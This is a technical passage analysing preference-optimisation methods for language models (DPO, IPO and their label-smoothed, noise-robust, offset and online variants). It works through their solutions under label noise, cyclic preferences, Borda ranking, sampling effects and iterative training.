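| GPT-2 Small | 11% after 1 pass | 40% after 1,000 passes |
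| GPT-2 Medium | 11% after 1 pass | 44% after 1,000 passes |
| Mistral-7B | 11% after 1 pass | 44% after 3 passes |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% after 1 pass | 52% after 3 passes |

Within three passes, the large models were learning mostly from a few hard pairs, as the theory predicts. After one pass, though, every model had still learned almost equally from all its pairs, so a typical single-pass DPO run ends long before the maximum-margin direction dominates. In longer runs, the pairs that are hardest to fit have increasing influence, and in data with one label per pair these are likely to include the mislabelled ones.

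The theory's linear approximation holds for small changes in the weights, but the theorem describes what happens as the change becomes infinitely large. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. The theorem also assumes gradient descent. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which changes how the length of a weight change is measured, so it can lead to a different direction.

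## Nearly certain labels, noise and label smoothing

When one response wins every comparison against another, DPO's gap between the two can grow without limit, but a single loss is enough to stop it. Suppose a dataset has only two responses, y and y′, and many comparisons between them, of which y won a share p. With h for h(y, y′) and T for IPO's target gap, 1/(2τ), the average losses are

DPO: −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

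IPO: p(h − T)² + (1 − p)(h + T)².

Their slopes are β(σ(βh) − p) and 2(h − (2p − 1)T). Setting each slope to zero gives the gap at which training would end:

DPO: h = log(p/(1 − p))/β

IPO: h = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

| Win rate p | DPO gap | IPO gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20/β | 0.40/τ |
| 0.99 | 4.60/β | 0.49/τ |
| 0.999 | 6.91/β | 0.499/τ |
| 1 | infinite | 0.5/τ |

Raising the win rate from 0.9 to 0.999 triples DPO's gap but increases IPO's by only a quarter. Which behaviour is better depends on how much of the rise in win rate reflects real preference rather than label noise.

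### Two readings of a near-certain win

DPO's solution can depend heavily on very few votes. With 1,000 comparisons, even reference odds and a coefficient of 1 for both methods, DPO's policy gives y odds of 999:1 if y won 999 times. Switching one vote from y to y′ would cut these odds to 499:1, while IPO's odds would change by 0.1%. Near an even split, the same switch would change DPO's odds by only 0.4%.

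Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but wins only 25% of its comparisons with the third and fourth. With a uniform reference policy and a regularisation coefficient of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, while DPO favoured the first. They attribute DPO's result to the 99% win rate.

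However, the win rates alone don't explain this result. At DPO's minimum, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, this ranks the responses by average win rate, which puts the fourth well ahead. The fourth also has the higher average log odds, 0.82 against 0.60, so it would also rank first under the ΨPO objective with the logit. The first response must have come out ahead for another reason, such as which comparisons were sampled or how long training ran. The logit can still have the effect they describe. Raising the 99% to 99.7% would give the first response the highest average log odds, while adding less than 0.002 to its average win rate.

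IPO has the opposite weakness. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and raters have compared a and b only with a third response, x. If a beats x 90% of the time and b beats x 99.9% of the time, raters would choose b over a about 99% of the time. With regularisation coefficients of 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO makes b 111 times as likely as a, but IPO makes it only 1.1 times as likely. Adding as many direct comparisons between a and b as there are between each of them and x would raise IPO's ratio to about 1.4.

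If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, DPO's figure of 111 may be wrong too. For example, a tenth of raters might always choose the shorter response, with x and b equally short and a longer but otherwise as good as b. Those raters would account for all of x's wins over a. In a direct comparison, b would beat a only 55% of the time, which is much closer to IPO's estimate.

### What flipped labels do

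Suppose every careful rater would prefer y, but random errors reverse a fraction ε of the labels. The observed win rate is then 1 − ε, so DPO's gap ends at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β and IPO's at (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). Xu and colleagues prove that training on the averaged loss converges to these values for any ε between 0 and 1/2. They call the change in DPO a phase transition because any amount of noise makes the unlimited gap finite.

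If the true win rate is p, flipping a fraction ε of the labels changes the observed rate to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This multiplies IPO's gap by 1 − 2ε for every p, which is equivalent to raising τ. DPO's gaps shrink unevenly. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces the gap by a fifth for a 60% win rate and by more than half for a 99% win rate. Label noise therefore restores some of the regularisation that DPO lacks on clean data.

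The theorem averages over flips, so it describes a pair that has labels in both directions. When each pair has only one label, an error reverses that label and the pair's data are still unanimous. A network that memorised every label would widen the gaps on correct and reversed pairs without limit, in opposite directions. Noise limits the gap only as long as the network can't distinguish correct pairs from reversed ones.

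To test the prediction, Xu and colleagues repeated their DPO runs on 500 MATH problems (β = 0.1) with some labels flipped. They kept the constant β/4.4 they had fitted to the clean run.

| Share of labels flipped | Formula with β | Formula with β/4.4 | Measured DPO gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 1,041 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The gaps fall in the predicted order, and their sizes roughly match the predictions, apart from the fitted constant. The drop from 1,041 to 114 is less conclusive than it looks, since one clean run with a different random seed had a gap of only 152.

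Their other datasets give better evidence that noise sets a common end point. With clean labels, the gaps on the full MATH set, GSM8K and MBPP differed almost threefold. With 10% of labels flipped, they were 44, 41 and 46, about twice the formula's 22. Xu and colleagues suggest that the correction to β shrinks as the dataset grows, but size can't be the whole explanation, because MBPP has only 374 problems, fewer than the MATH subset that needed a correction factor of 4.4.

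A finite gap doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the right preferences. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) studies whether the model learns them, for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. It derives how the generalisation guarantee changes with ε and gives conditions under which generalisation is robust to noise.

### Conservative DPO

A developer can get the regularising effect of noise without corrupting any data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, attribute the method to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. It applies label smoothing, a standard technique in classification, to preference pairs. The loss for a pair is

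−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh),

where the developer chooses ε between 0 and 1/2. This is the average DPO loss for a win rate of 1 − ε, so its minimum on a single pair is at h = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. Each comparison now counts as a small fraction of a win for the loser, which adds an arrow in the other direction to the win graph. Any dataset whose comparisons link all the responses therefore meets Ford's condition for a finite solution.

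Label smoothing differs from modelling the errors exactly. If random errors reverse labels at rate ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh). The exact loss is the negative log of this probability. It keeps falling as h grows, so a unanimous pair still has no finite solution. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the conservative loss used in label smoothing is an upper bound on the exact loss. Smoothing gives a finite solution because it minimises this bound instead of the exact loss.

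That end point can be very far from the reference. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, which both look like ordinary settings, it is at a gap of 22. If the reference odds are even, that gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one, compared with 9 to one when β = 1.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, an earlier version of *C2-DPO*, argue that IPO keeps the KL penalty working merely because it uses soft labels, and that conservative DPO does the same with DPO's usual loss. On one pair they are right. The two methods have the same end point when log((1 − ε)/ε)/β = 1/(2τ), which gives

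ε = σ(−β/(2τ)).

When β and τ are both 0.1, conservative DPO matches IPO only with heavy smoothing (ε = 0.378). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it matches IPO with τ ≈ 0.023.

The methods no longer match when a pair has mixed labels or when several pairs share responses. The table compares their gaps for two responses with a win rate of 75%, and for neighbouring responses in the strict order of three (a over b, b over c, a over c). It uses β = 1, with τ chosen so that the methods match on one unanimous pair.

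| ε | Gap on one unanimous pair, both methods | 75% win rate: conservative DPO, IPO | Neighbours in a strict order: conservative DPO, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.378 | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.85, 1.10 | 1.63, 1.46 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.07, 2.30 | 3.91, 3.06 |

With heavy smoothing, conservative DPO and IPO behave almost identically, because βh stays small and the conservative loss is close to a parabola. With light smoothing, conservative DPO stays closer to the reference than IPO on the mixed pair and moves further from it on the strict order. Changing ε can't correct both differences, since they are in opposite directions.

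The difference on the strict order arises because conservative DPO does little to narrow gaps that are too large. The slope of its loss has size at most β(1 − ε) below the end point and at most βε above it. With ε = 0.01, the strongest pull to narrow a gap is 99 times weaker than the strongest push to widen it. The pair (a, c), whose gap is too large, therefore hardly restrains the other two pairs. IPO's pull is equally strong on both sides of its end point and grows with distance. Conservative DPO's bounded slope can make training more stable, but a gap widened by training on other pairs will be slow to narrow again.

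Evidence that smoothing produces the predicted gap in language models is weak. Xu and colleagues smoothed the labels of SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the final gap fell from 1,605 to 341. The gaps were in the predicted order, but they were 21 to 36 times the size that the formula gives. The runs may have stopped well before any end point, because 5,000 steps at four pairs per step cover only a third of the 60,000 pairs. Without smoothing, Xu and colleagues report a gap above 500 that was still growing. Three of the smoothed runs also passed 500, so the sweep doesn't show that smoothing made the gap finite.

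Xu and colleagues also found that conservative DPO scored about one point lower than ordinary DPO for each of three models on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions that a program can check. They suggest that the frozen reference already limits DPO's gaps, so smoothing only removes useful gradient. That explanation seems to conflict with their own finding that DPO's gaps grow without limit despite a frozen reference.

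### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues treat noise as a bias to remove. They want the policy that DPO would have learned from clean labels. If ℓ(h) = −log σ(βh) is the DPO loss, their robust DPO loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)]/(1 − 2ε).

Apart from the scaling, this loss differs from conservative DPO only in the minus sign. To see why it removes the bias, suppose the clean label gives a gap of h and an error flips the label with probability ε. When we average over both outcomes, the ℓ(−h) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(h) is ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average robust loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones.

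The correction has a drawback on unanimous pairs. Since σ(−t) = e^(−t)σ(t), it follows that ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + βh. Substituting this into the robust loss gives

ℓ(h) − βh · ε/(1 − 2ε).

As h grows, the first term falls to zero and the second falls to minus infinity, so the loss is unbounded below. DPO's loss never goes below zero, and its slope shrinks towards zero. Chowdhury and colleagues show in a lemma that the robust loss adds a constant βε/(1 − 2ε) to the size of DPO's slope, so its own slope is always at least that large. In the earlier one-pair example with β = 0.1, DPO's gap reached 99 after a million units of time. With robust DPO and ε = 0.1, it would pass 25,000 in the same time.

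The problem extends to pairs that are not quite unanimous. For an observed win rate p, the robust loss has its minimum where σ(βh) = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). No finite gap h satisfies this if p is 1 − ε or more. With ε = 0.1, a pair with a 95% win rate has no finite solution, although ordinary DPO's minimum is at a gap of 2.94/β. Chance can produce such pairs even when the developer knows the flip rate exactly. If y is always better and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten comparisons will contain at most one error 74% of the time, and then the robust loss has no minimum.

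This doesn't contradict the guarantees that Chowdhury and colleagues prove, because their proofs assume bounded parameters and log-ratios. Under those assumptions, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as DPO with clean labels, or 25 times as many when ε = 0.4.

In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, after flipping 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews. After 1,000 steps on the noisy labels, robust DPO had a mean score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Also on the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

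The order of the three DPO variants fits the formulas. Flipping 40% of the labels on a one-sided pair reduces DPO's end point to 0.41/β. Adding smoothing with ε = 0.4 reduces it further to 0.08/β, so conservative DPO regularises twice for the same noise. But the experiment could not show the harm an unbounded loss can do, because training lasted less than two passes through the data and the sentiment score doesn't penalise a policy for moving far from the reference.

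Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction applies to IPO. There it is harmless, since the corrected loss is

h² − 2hT/(1 − 2ε) + T²,

which has its minimum at T/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the target gap rises by a quarter, and with ε = 0.4 it becomes five times as large. Robust IPO is therefore just IPO with τ multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and a developer who tunes τ gains nothing from it.

All these methods use one ε for the whole dataset, although some labels are much more doubtful than others. *RE-PO* instead estimates the probability that each label is correct. It uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting the model.

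### DPO with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, change DPO for a different reason. DPO's labels don't record how strongly a rater prefers the winner. Their loss is

−log σ(βh − Δ),

where the offset Δ is larger for pairs with a larger difference in quality. They compute it as α · f(score of the winner − score of the loser), where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the effect. The scores can come from a classifier or from human ratings.

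Like the target margins described earlier, the offset shifts the loss curve by Δ/β but doesn't create an end point for a unanimous pair. It still affects the gap reached in finite training. Under gradient descent on a single pair, the gap after a long time t is approximately (Δ + log(2β²t))/β, so a larger offset makes the gap larger by a constant amount.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews and compared models by average reward and KL divergence from the original model. Their method, DPO with an offset, tended to give a better trade-off between the two. It produced all of the models that no other model beat on both measures when trained on 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of them when trained on 7,500.

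A developer can combine an offset with label smoothing. Replacing βh with βh − Δ in the conservative loss puts the minimum for one pair at

h = (Δ + log((1 − ε)/ε))/β.

Smoothing makes the end point finite, and the offset sets a separate end point for each pair, whereas IPO and conservative DPO use the same one for every pair. Xu and colleagues' smoothed version of SimPO also combines smoothing with an offset, but its offset is the same for every pair.

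## Cyclic and conflicting preferences

In a cycle, labels on different pairs contradict each other even when all the labels on each pair agree, whereas a wrong label contradicts other labels on the same pair. The simplest cycle has one comparison per pair: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not train DPO or IPO on this dataset.

The three gaps around a cycle always sum to zero. Write them as h₁ = h(a, b), h₂ = h(b, c) and h₃ = h(c, a), and let T be IPO's target gap, 1/(2τ). IPO's total loss is then

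(h₁ − T)² + (h₂ − T)² + (h₃ − T)² = h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + 3T²,

because the terms −2Th₁, −2Th₂ and −2Th₃ cancel. The loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero. DPO's loss on a comparison is a strictly convex function of the gap, so its average over three gaps with a mean of zero is lowest when every gap is zero. Both methods therefore return the reference policy exactly, at every β and τ.

Each comparison pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, but every response wins once and loses once, so the effects cancel. The average loss therefore stays at its starting value, 0.693 for DPO and T² for IPO.

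### A cycle with one stronger link

Now suppose that a beat b three times, while b still beat c once and c beat a once. Let x = βh(a, b). The other two comparisons are symmetric, so at DPO's minimum βh(b, c) and βh(c, a) both equal −x/2. The total loss is −3 log σ(x) − 2 log σ(−x/2), and setting its slope to zero gives

3σ(−x) = σ(x/2).

The solution is x ≈ 1.28, so DPO's gap between a and b is about 1.28/β. IPO minimises 3(h − T)² + 2(h/2 + T)², where h is the gap between a and b. The minimum is at h = 4T/7, or about 0.29/τ. Both gaps are finite, and they are inversely proportional to β and τ respectively. The table gives the probabilities for a uniform reference policy.

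| Coefficient (β for DPO, τ for IPO) | DPO: a, b, c | IPO: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.355, 0.312, 0.333 | 0.338, 0.329, 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.553, 0.154, 0.292 | 0.382, 0.287, 0.331 |
| 0.1 | 0.998, 0.000003, 0.002 | 0.771, 0.044, 0.185 |

DPO moves further than IPO at equal coefficients, as in earlier examples. Setting β to about 4.5τ would give both methods the same gaps.

Both methods rank c above b, although b beat c in their only comparison. Placing b above c would put a even further above c, which conflicts with c's win over a. With three losses to a, b also has the worst overall record.

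If a had beaten b 100 times, DPO's gap would be about 4.7/β and IPO's about 0.49/τ, just short of its target. With more wins, IPO's gap hardly changes, but DPO's grows by about 2.3/β each time the number of wins increases tenfold. The cycle therefore keeps DPO's gap finite, but not necessarily small.

### Both methods rank responses by Borda score

A response's Borda score is its unweighted average win rate against the other responses. If raters compare every pair equally often, DPO and IPO both rank responses by Borda score.

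For DPO, let s(y) = β log(π(y)/πref(y)), so that βh(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′). Expected and actual wins are equal at the minimum, so with equal numbers of comparisons, for every y

Σ σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = Σ p(y ≻ y′),

where p is the observed win rate and both sums run over the other responses. Adding ½ to each side, for y against itself, turns the left side into G(s(y)), where G(t) is the sum of σ(t − s(y′)) over all the responses. G is the same function for every y and is strictly increasing. A response with a higher total win rate therefore has a higher s.

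For IPO, the gap between two responses is the difference in their total win rates divided by nτ, where n is the number of responses. The ranking by π(y)/πref(y), which measures how much training has favoured each response, is therefore again the ranking by total win rate. With a uniform reference policy, the final probabilities also follow this ranking, but otherwise they may not.

The proof also works for unequal sampling, provided that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution μ. Each term in the sums is then weighted by μ(y′), as in the condition Chen and colleagues derive for DPO's optimum. With unlimited data sampled this way, DPO and IPO both rank responses by g(y), the average win rate against opponents from μ, so they favour the same response in any pair, although the size of the gap between the two responses can differ.

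Holliday and colleagues credit the DPO result to Anderson and colleagues, who proved it in a 2009 paper for raters who rank all the responses. Holliday and colleagues also show that IPO's solution is a reference-weighted form of proportional Borda, a voting rule that picks a winner at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. DPO's solution does not take this form because its scores aren't evenly spaced in the same way.

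This difference affects what happens when another rater joins. In voting theory, positive involvement means that adding a voter who ranks a candidate first never hurts that candidate. Negative involvement means that adding a voter who ranks a candidate last never helps that candidate. Holliday and colleagues prove that proportional Borda satisfies both conditions and DPO satisfies neither.

IPO can violate positive involvement too, because it averages over raters instead of adding up their scores. Suppose one rater ranks three responses a-b-c and another ranks them a-c-b. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the probability of a under IPO is 0.987. Adding another rater who ranks them a-b-c lowers this slightly, to 0.985, even though the new rater puts a first.

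### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose that *a* beats both *b* and *c* 51% of the time, and *b* beats *c* 99% of the time. Response *a* is then a Condorcet winner, voting theorists' term for an option that a majority prefers to each alternative. Counting ½ for each response against itself, the total win rates are 1.52 for *a*, 1.98 for *b* and 1.00 for *c*. Both DPO and IPO therefore rank *b* first.

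| Coefficient | DPO: a, b, c | IPO: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.39, 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.001, 0.999, under 0.001 | 0.17, 0.80, 0.03 |

Almost the same win rates arise if 51% of raters rank the responses a-b-c and the other 49% rank them b-c-a. A narrow majority then puts a first and everyone else puts it last, while every rater puts b first or second. Many people would consider b the better response for a model that serves both groups, so failing to choose the Condorcet winner, here a, isn't always a fault.

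More worryingly, c determines the result. If the data contained only a and b, both methods would favour a. With c included, b gains from beating a response that every rater ranks below it. If c is a poor response that the developer sampled by accident, it shouldn't affect the choice between two good ones.

### The four-response example

The Borda result lets us check Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' four-response experiment, in which IPO picked the fourth response and DPO the first. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

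| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats all of them.

Under equal sampling, both DPO and IPO rank the responses by total win rate, with y4 first, followed by y1, y3 and y2. Solving DPO's equations gives scores s of 0 for y4 and about −0.85, −1.11 and −1.37 for y1, y3 and y2. With these scores, y4's predicted win rates sum to σ(0.85) + σ(1.11) + σ(1.37) ≈ 2.25, which matches the sum of its three win rates of 0.75 in the data. With a uniform reference, y4 is about 5,000 times as likely as y1 at DPO's optimum with β = 0.1, and about 7 times as likely at IPO's optimum with τ = 0.1.

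Drawing some responses more often than others could put y1 first. If y2 makes up 70% of the draws and the other responses make up 10% each, y1 has an average win rate of 0.79 and y4 has 0.73. But IPO would then also favour y1, so uneven sampling can't explain why DPO and IPO disagreed.

DPO and IPO can rank different responses first if one pair appears far more often than the rest. Suppose the data contain k comparisons of y1 with y2 for every comparison of any other pair. DPO ranks y1 first once k exceeds about 22, while IPO keeps y4 first however large k becomes. At k = 100, DPO's gap between y1 and y4 is about 0.18/β in favour of y1, and IPO's is about 0.009/τ in favour of y4.

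This happens because a 99% win rate requires a DPO gap of 4.6/β, over four times the 1.1/β for a 75% win rate. When the pair y1 and y2 dominates the data, DPO has to fit that pair's large gap closely, which lifts y1 above y4. The corresponding IPO gaps are 0.49/τ and 0.25/τ, and the larger one is never quite large enough to lift y1 above y4.

The effect that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe is therefore possible, but it needs very lopsided data. They don't say how they sampled the comparisons for this experiment, and they didn't release their code, so the reason for the discrepancy is unknown. A small, unrepresentative sample could also have produced it. The example is weak evidence that DPO and IPO prefer different responses in general.

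### How sampling changes the ranking

In the example with the Condorcet winner a, the difference between the average win rates of a and b is

g(a) − g(b) = 0.01 − 0.49μ(c).

Response a therefore ranks first only if c makes up less than about 2% of the samples. Two developers with the same raters and the same three responses could train models with opposite rankings just because their sampling models generate c at different rates.

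Chen and colleagues prove that, for any sampling distribution fixed in advance, some set of preferences has a Condorcet winner that IPO doesn't rank first. In their construction, which resembles the example above, the winner narrowly beats its closest rival, but the rival does much better than the winner against a third response.

If the developer can choose μ after seeing the preferences, they can always rank the Condorcet winner first by making nearly every sample the winner. The winner is then compared with itself almost every time, so its average win rate is about one half, while every other response is usually compared with the winner and wins less than half the time. When no Condorcet winner exists, a suitable μ can still rank every member of the Smith set above all other responses. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it.

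This is hard to use directly, since the developer would need to know the winner before collecting the comparisons that identify it. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from early comparisons and leave the method to future work. They also argue that suitable distributions are plausible, because good language models already produce better responses more often.

Even a complete ranking without cycles doesn't guarantee the right order. Chen and colleagues construct preferences over any number of responses in which sampling can move the best response to any position except last. With four responses, for example, the best narrowly beats each of the others, while the second and third almost always beat any response ranked below them. If nearly all the samples are the fourth response, the best response comes third because its average win rate is just above ½, while those of the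 second and third are close to 1. For some other preferences, no sampling distribution that includes every response reproduces the whole order.

When preferences are strongly transitive, IPO cannot reverse the order of two responses, however the opponents are weighted. Strong transitivity means that if i is preferred to j and j to k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Each response therefore does at least as well as any lower-ranked response against every opponent. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model are always strongly transitive. The preferences in the example with a, b and c are not, because a beats c only 51% of the time, while b beats c 99% of the time.

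All these ranking results also apply to DPO when the two responses are drawn independently from μ and DPO's optimum is finite, because DPO then ranks responses by the same g(y).

Sampling can change the size of IPO's gaps even when it can't change their order. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. IPO's gap between a and b is about 0.23/τ if nearly all the samples are a or b, but only 0.15/τ if nearly all are c. Both a and b usually beat c, so comparisons with c do little to separate them. DPO's gap is 1/β in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution μ exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. This independence is an advantage for DPO, but if the model is wrong, collecting more data from the same μ won't remove the dependence on sampling for either method.

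Chen and colleagues give conditions under which sampling more of the higher-ranked responses widens IPO's gaps between responses. These conditions hold, for example, when there are a few good responses and many poor ones that nearly always lose. If the sampling model improves and produces fewer poor responses, IPO separates the good ones more sharply, even at the same τ. This matters when developers use the trained model to generate the next set of comparisons.

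### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, using the latest model to generate new responses for comparison. Some also replace the reference policy with a more recent model. Chen and colleagues analyse a simple version of this iterative training, in which each round reaches its exact optimum. A fraction λ of the samples comes from the current policy, π_t, and the rest from a fixed distribution. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how closely the reference follows the current policy. The original reference stays if α = 0, and each round's result becomes the next reference if α = 1.

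For IPO, the log odds between two responses after the next round are

α × (their log odds under π_t) + (1 − α) × (their log odds under πref) + (g_t(y) − g_t(y′))/τ,

where g_t is the average win rate against that round's sampling distribution.

#### Oscillation under a cycle

Suppose that response a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability ½ + m, and that the original reference and the fixed sampling distribution are uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, so another round leaves it unchanged. But if the current policy produces response a slightly more often than b or c, then a is a more frequent opponent in the next round, so c has the highest average win rate and gains probability. The extra c raises b's win rate in the following round, and the extra b then raises a's.

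Whether these swings die out or grow depends on the settings. Chen and colleagues show that the uniform policy is unstable under IPO if

α² + m²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

The condition for DPO has the same form, with β/4 in place of τ, which reflects the fourfold difference in coefficient scale found earlier. If all samples come from the current policy and the reference stays fixed, IPO with τ = 0.1 oscillates when each response beats the next more than about 67% of the time. Under the same conditions, DPO with β = 0.1 oscillates above about 54%.

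With α = 1, any amount of on-policy sampling makes the uniform policy unstable, however large the coefficient. A method that leaves the policy unchanged after one round on a balanced preference cycle can therefore make the policy cycle over many rounds.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger α makes oscillation more likely. This is true if τ stays the same, but changing α alone also changes the policy at which the rounds could settle. At a fixed point, π_t and π_{t+1} are equal, so the formula for the log odds gives

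h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/(τ(1 − α)),

where h still measures the gap from the original reference. The effective coefficient is τ(1 − α). A run with α = 0.8 and τ = 0.5 therefore has the same fixed points as one with α = 0 and τ = 0.1. For a fully on-policy cycle with win rates of 90%, the left side of the instability condition is 0.85 for the first run and 5.3 for the second. The first run is stable near the uniform policy, and the second isn't. Moving the reference part of the way can thus make training more stable if the developer raises τ in proportion, because each round then takes a smaller step.

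Chen and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy and for any preferences. With n responses, IPO converges if

α + λ(n − 1)/(4τ) < 1.

For four responses, τ = 0.1 and a fixed reference, this condition allows at most 13% of samples to come from the current policy. Many runs outside this limit will also converge, since the condition covers the worst case. The guarantee for DPO is far stricter. With four responses, a uniform fixed distribution and half the samples from the current policy, it requires β to exceed 128 even in the most favourable case, so it does not cover a developer who uses β = 0.1. This high threshold comes mainly from loose bounds in the proof, since the instability conditions for the two methods differ only by the factor of four.

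#### Collapse under a strong order

When preferences are strongly transitive, the danger is that the policy concentrates on one response. Chen and colleagues assume a strict version of this condition, in which each response does better than the next against at least one opponent. If α = 1, both DPO and IPO then converge, for any finite coefficient, to a policy that always writes the top response.

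IPO's finite target limits the distance from the current reference, but the total distance can grow without limit if each round uses the previous result as its reference. For three strictly ordered responses sampled equally, each round adds 1/(3τ) to the gap between neighbours in the ranking. Ten rounds with τ = 1 therefore add 10/3, the same as one round with τ = 0.1. The top response ends with a probability of 0.964, compared with 0.448 after a single round with τ = 1.

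If α is below 1, the original reference still has some influence and every response keeps a positive probability. However, the effective coefficient τ(1 − α) can be very small. With α = 0.95, it is a twentieth of τ, which can be practically equivalent to collapse.

Chen and colleagues also list on-policy sampling as a cause of collapse, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the strict-order example, the policy collapses even though all samples come from a fixed uniform distribution. In their simulations on strongly transitive preferences, the final policy became slightly more varied as λ increased, for both DPO and IPO. Refreshing the reference and using a small coefficient seem to matter much more.

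When the data for each training stage are fixed, the order of the stages doesn't affect the final result of DPO or IPO, because each stage multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on its own data. Holliday and colleagues call this property commutativity. It may not hold when the current policy generates the comparisons, because the first stage then affects the data in the second.

#### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

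To see how often these patterns appear, Chen and colleagues used scores from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability with the sigmoid function. This produced 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. They excluded the rest.

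They then calculated 3,000 rounds of IPO for each set. On the cyclic preferences, the average swing size grew as α or λ/τ increased, although it varied widely between sets. On the strongly transitive preferences, the policy moved towards a single response. DPO behaved similarly, except that α had little effect on swing size.

These simulations show that the theory doesn't depend on perfectly symmetrical cycles, but they give little evidence of how common cycles are among real raters. The cycles came from switching qualities at random between pairs, and even then fewer than 2% of prompts had one. The simulations also adjusted four probabilities directly instead of training a language model. In a real run, each round would stop short of its optimum, which could weaken or delay both problems.

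### Online IPO and the Nash equilibrium

Calandriello and colleagues studied online IPO, which draws new samples at every step. The current policy generates both responses in each pair, a trained preference model labels the winner, and the usual IPO loss updates the policy. The gradient calculation treats the sampled responses as fixed data. The reference policy remains the original one throughout training.

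The policy stops changing, on average, when it satisfies IPO's solution with μ replaced by the policy itself:

π(y) is proportional to πref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ),

where p(y ≻ π) is the average win rate of y against the policy's own responses. Calandriello and colleagues show that this policy is the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy and earns the probability that its response beats the other player's, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus τ times the other player's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Ordinary IPO finds the best policy against a fixed opponent, μ, whereas online IPO looks for a policy that is the best reply to itself.

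They also prove that online IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff in this game against a copy of itself. This connects IPO to Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues had developed separately to find the same equilibrium.

Online IPO reduces the influence of poor responses. In the example where a beats each of b and c 51% of the time, ordinary IPO with equal sampling gives b the highest probability at every τ. Online IPO with a uniform reference gives a the highest probability once τ is below about 0.08. At τ = 0.01, the equilibrium policy produces a 73% of the time, b 27% and c almost never. Few comparisons then include c, so b gains little from beating it. This requires weak regularisation, because at τ = 0.1 the policy still produces c about 4% of the time, which is enough to keep b slightly ahead.

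On a balanced cycle with a uniform reference, the equilibrium is the uniform policy, so online IPO has the same solution as ordinary IPO. Online IPO can also avoid the oscillation that occurs when each round trains to completion. Small updates correspond to an α close to 1 and a proportionally larger τ. In that limit, the instability condition is not met at any positive effective coefficient, and a policy near uniform spirals towards the uniform policy, but larger updates can still overshoot.

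Strengthening raters' preference for a response can lower its equilibrium probability. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 60% of the time, and regularisation is extremely weak. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If a's win rate against b rises to 90%, a's probability halves to one sixth, b's also falls to one sixth, and c's rises to two thirds. This happens because b now loses to a much more often, which makes c, the response that beats a, more valuable.

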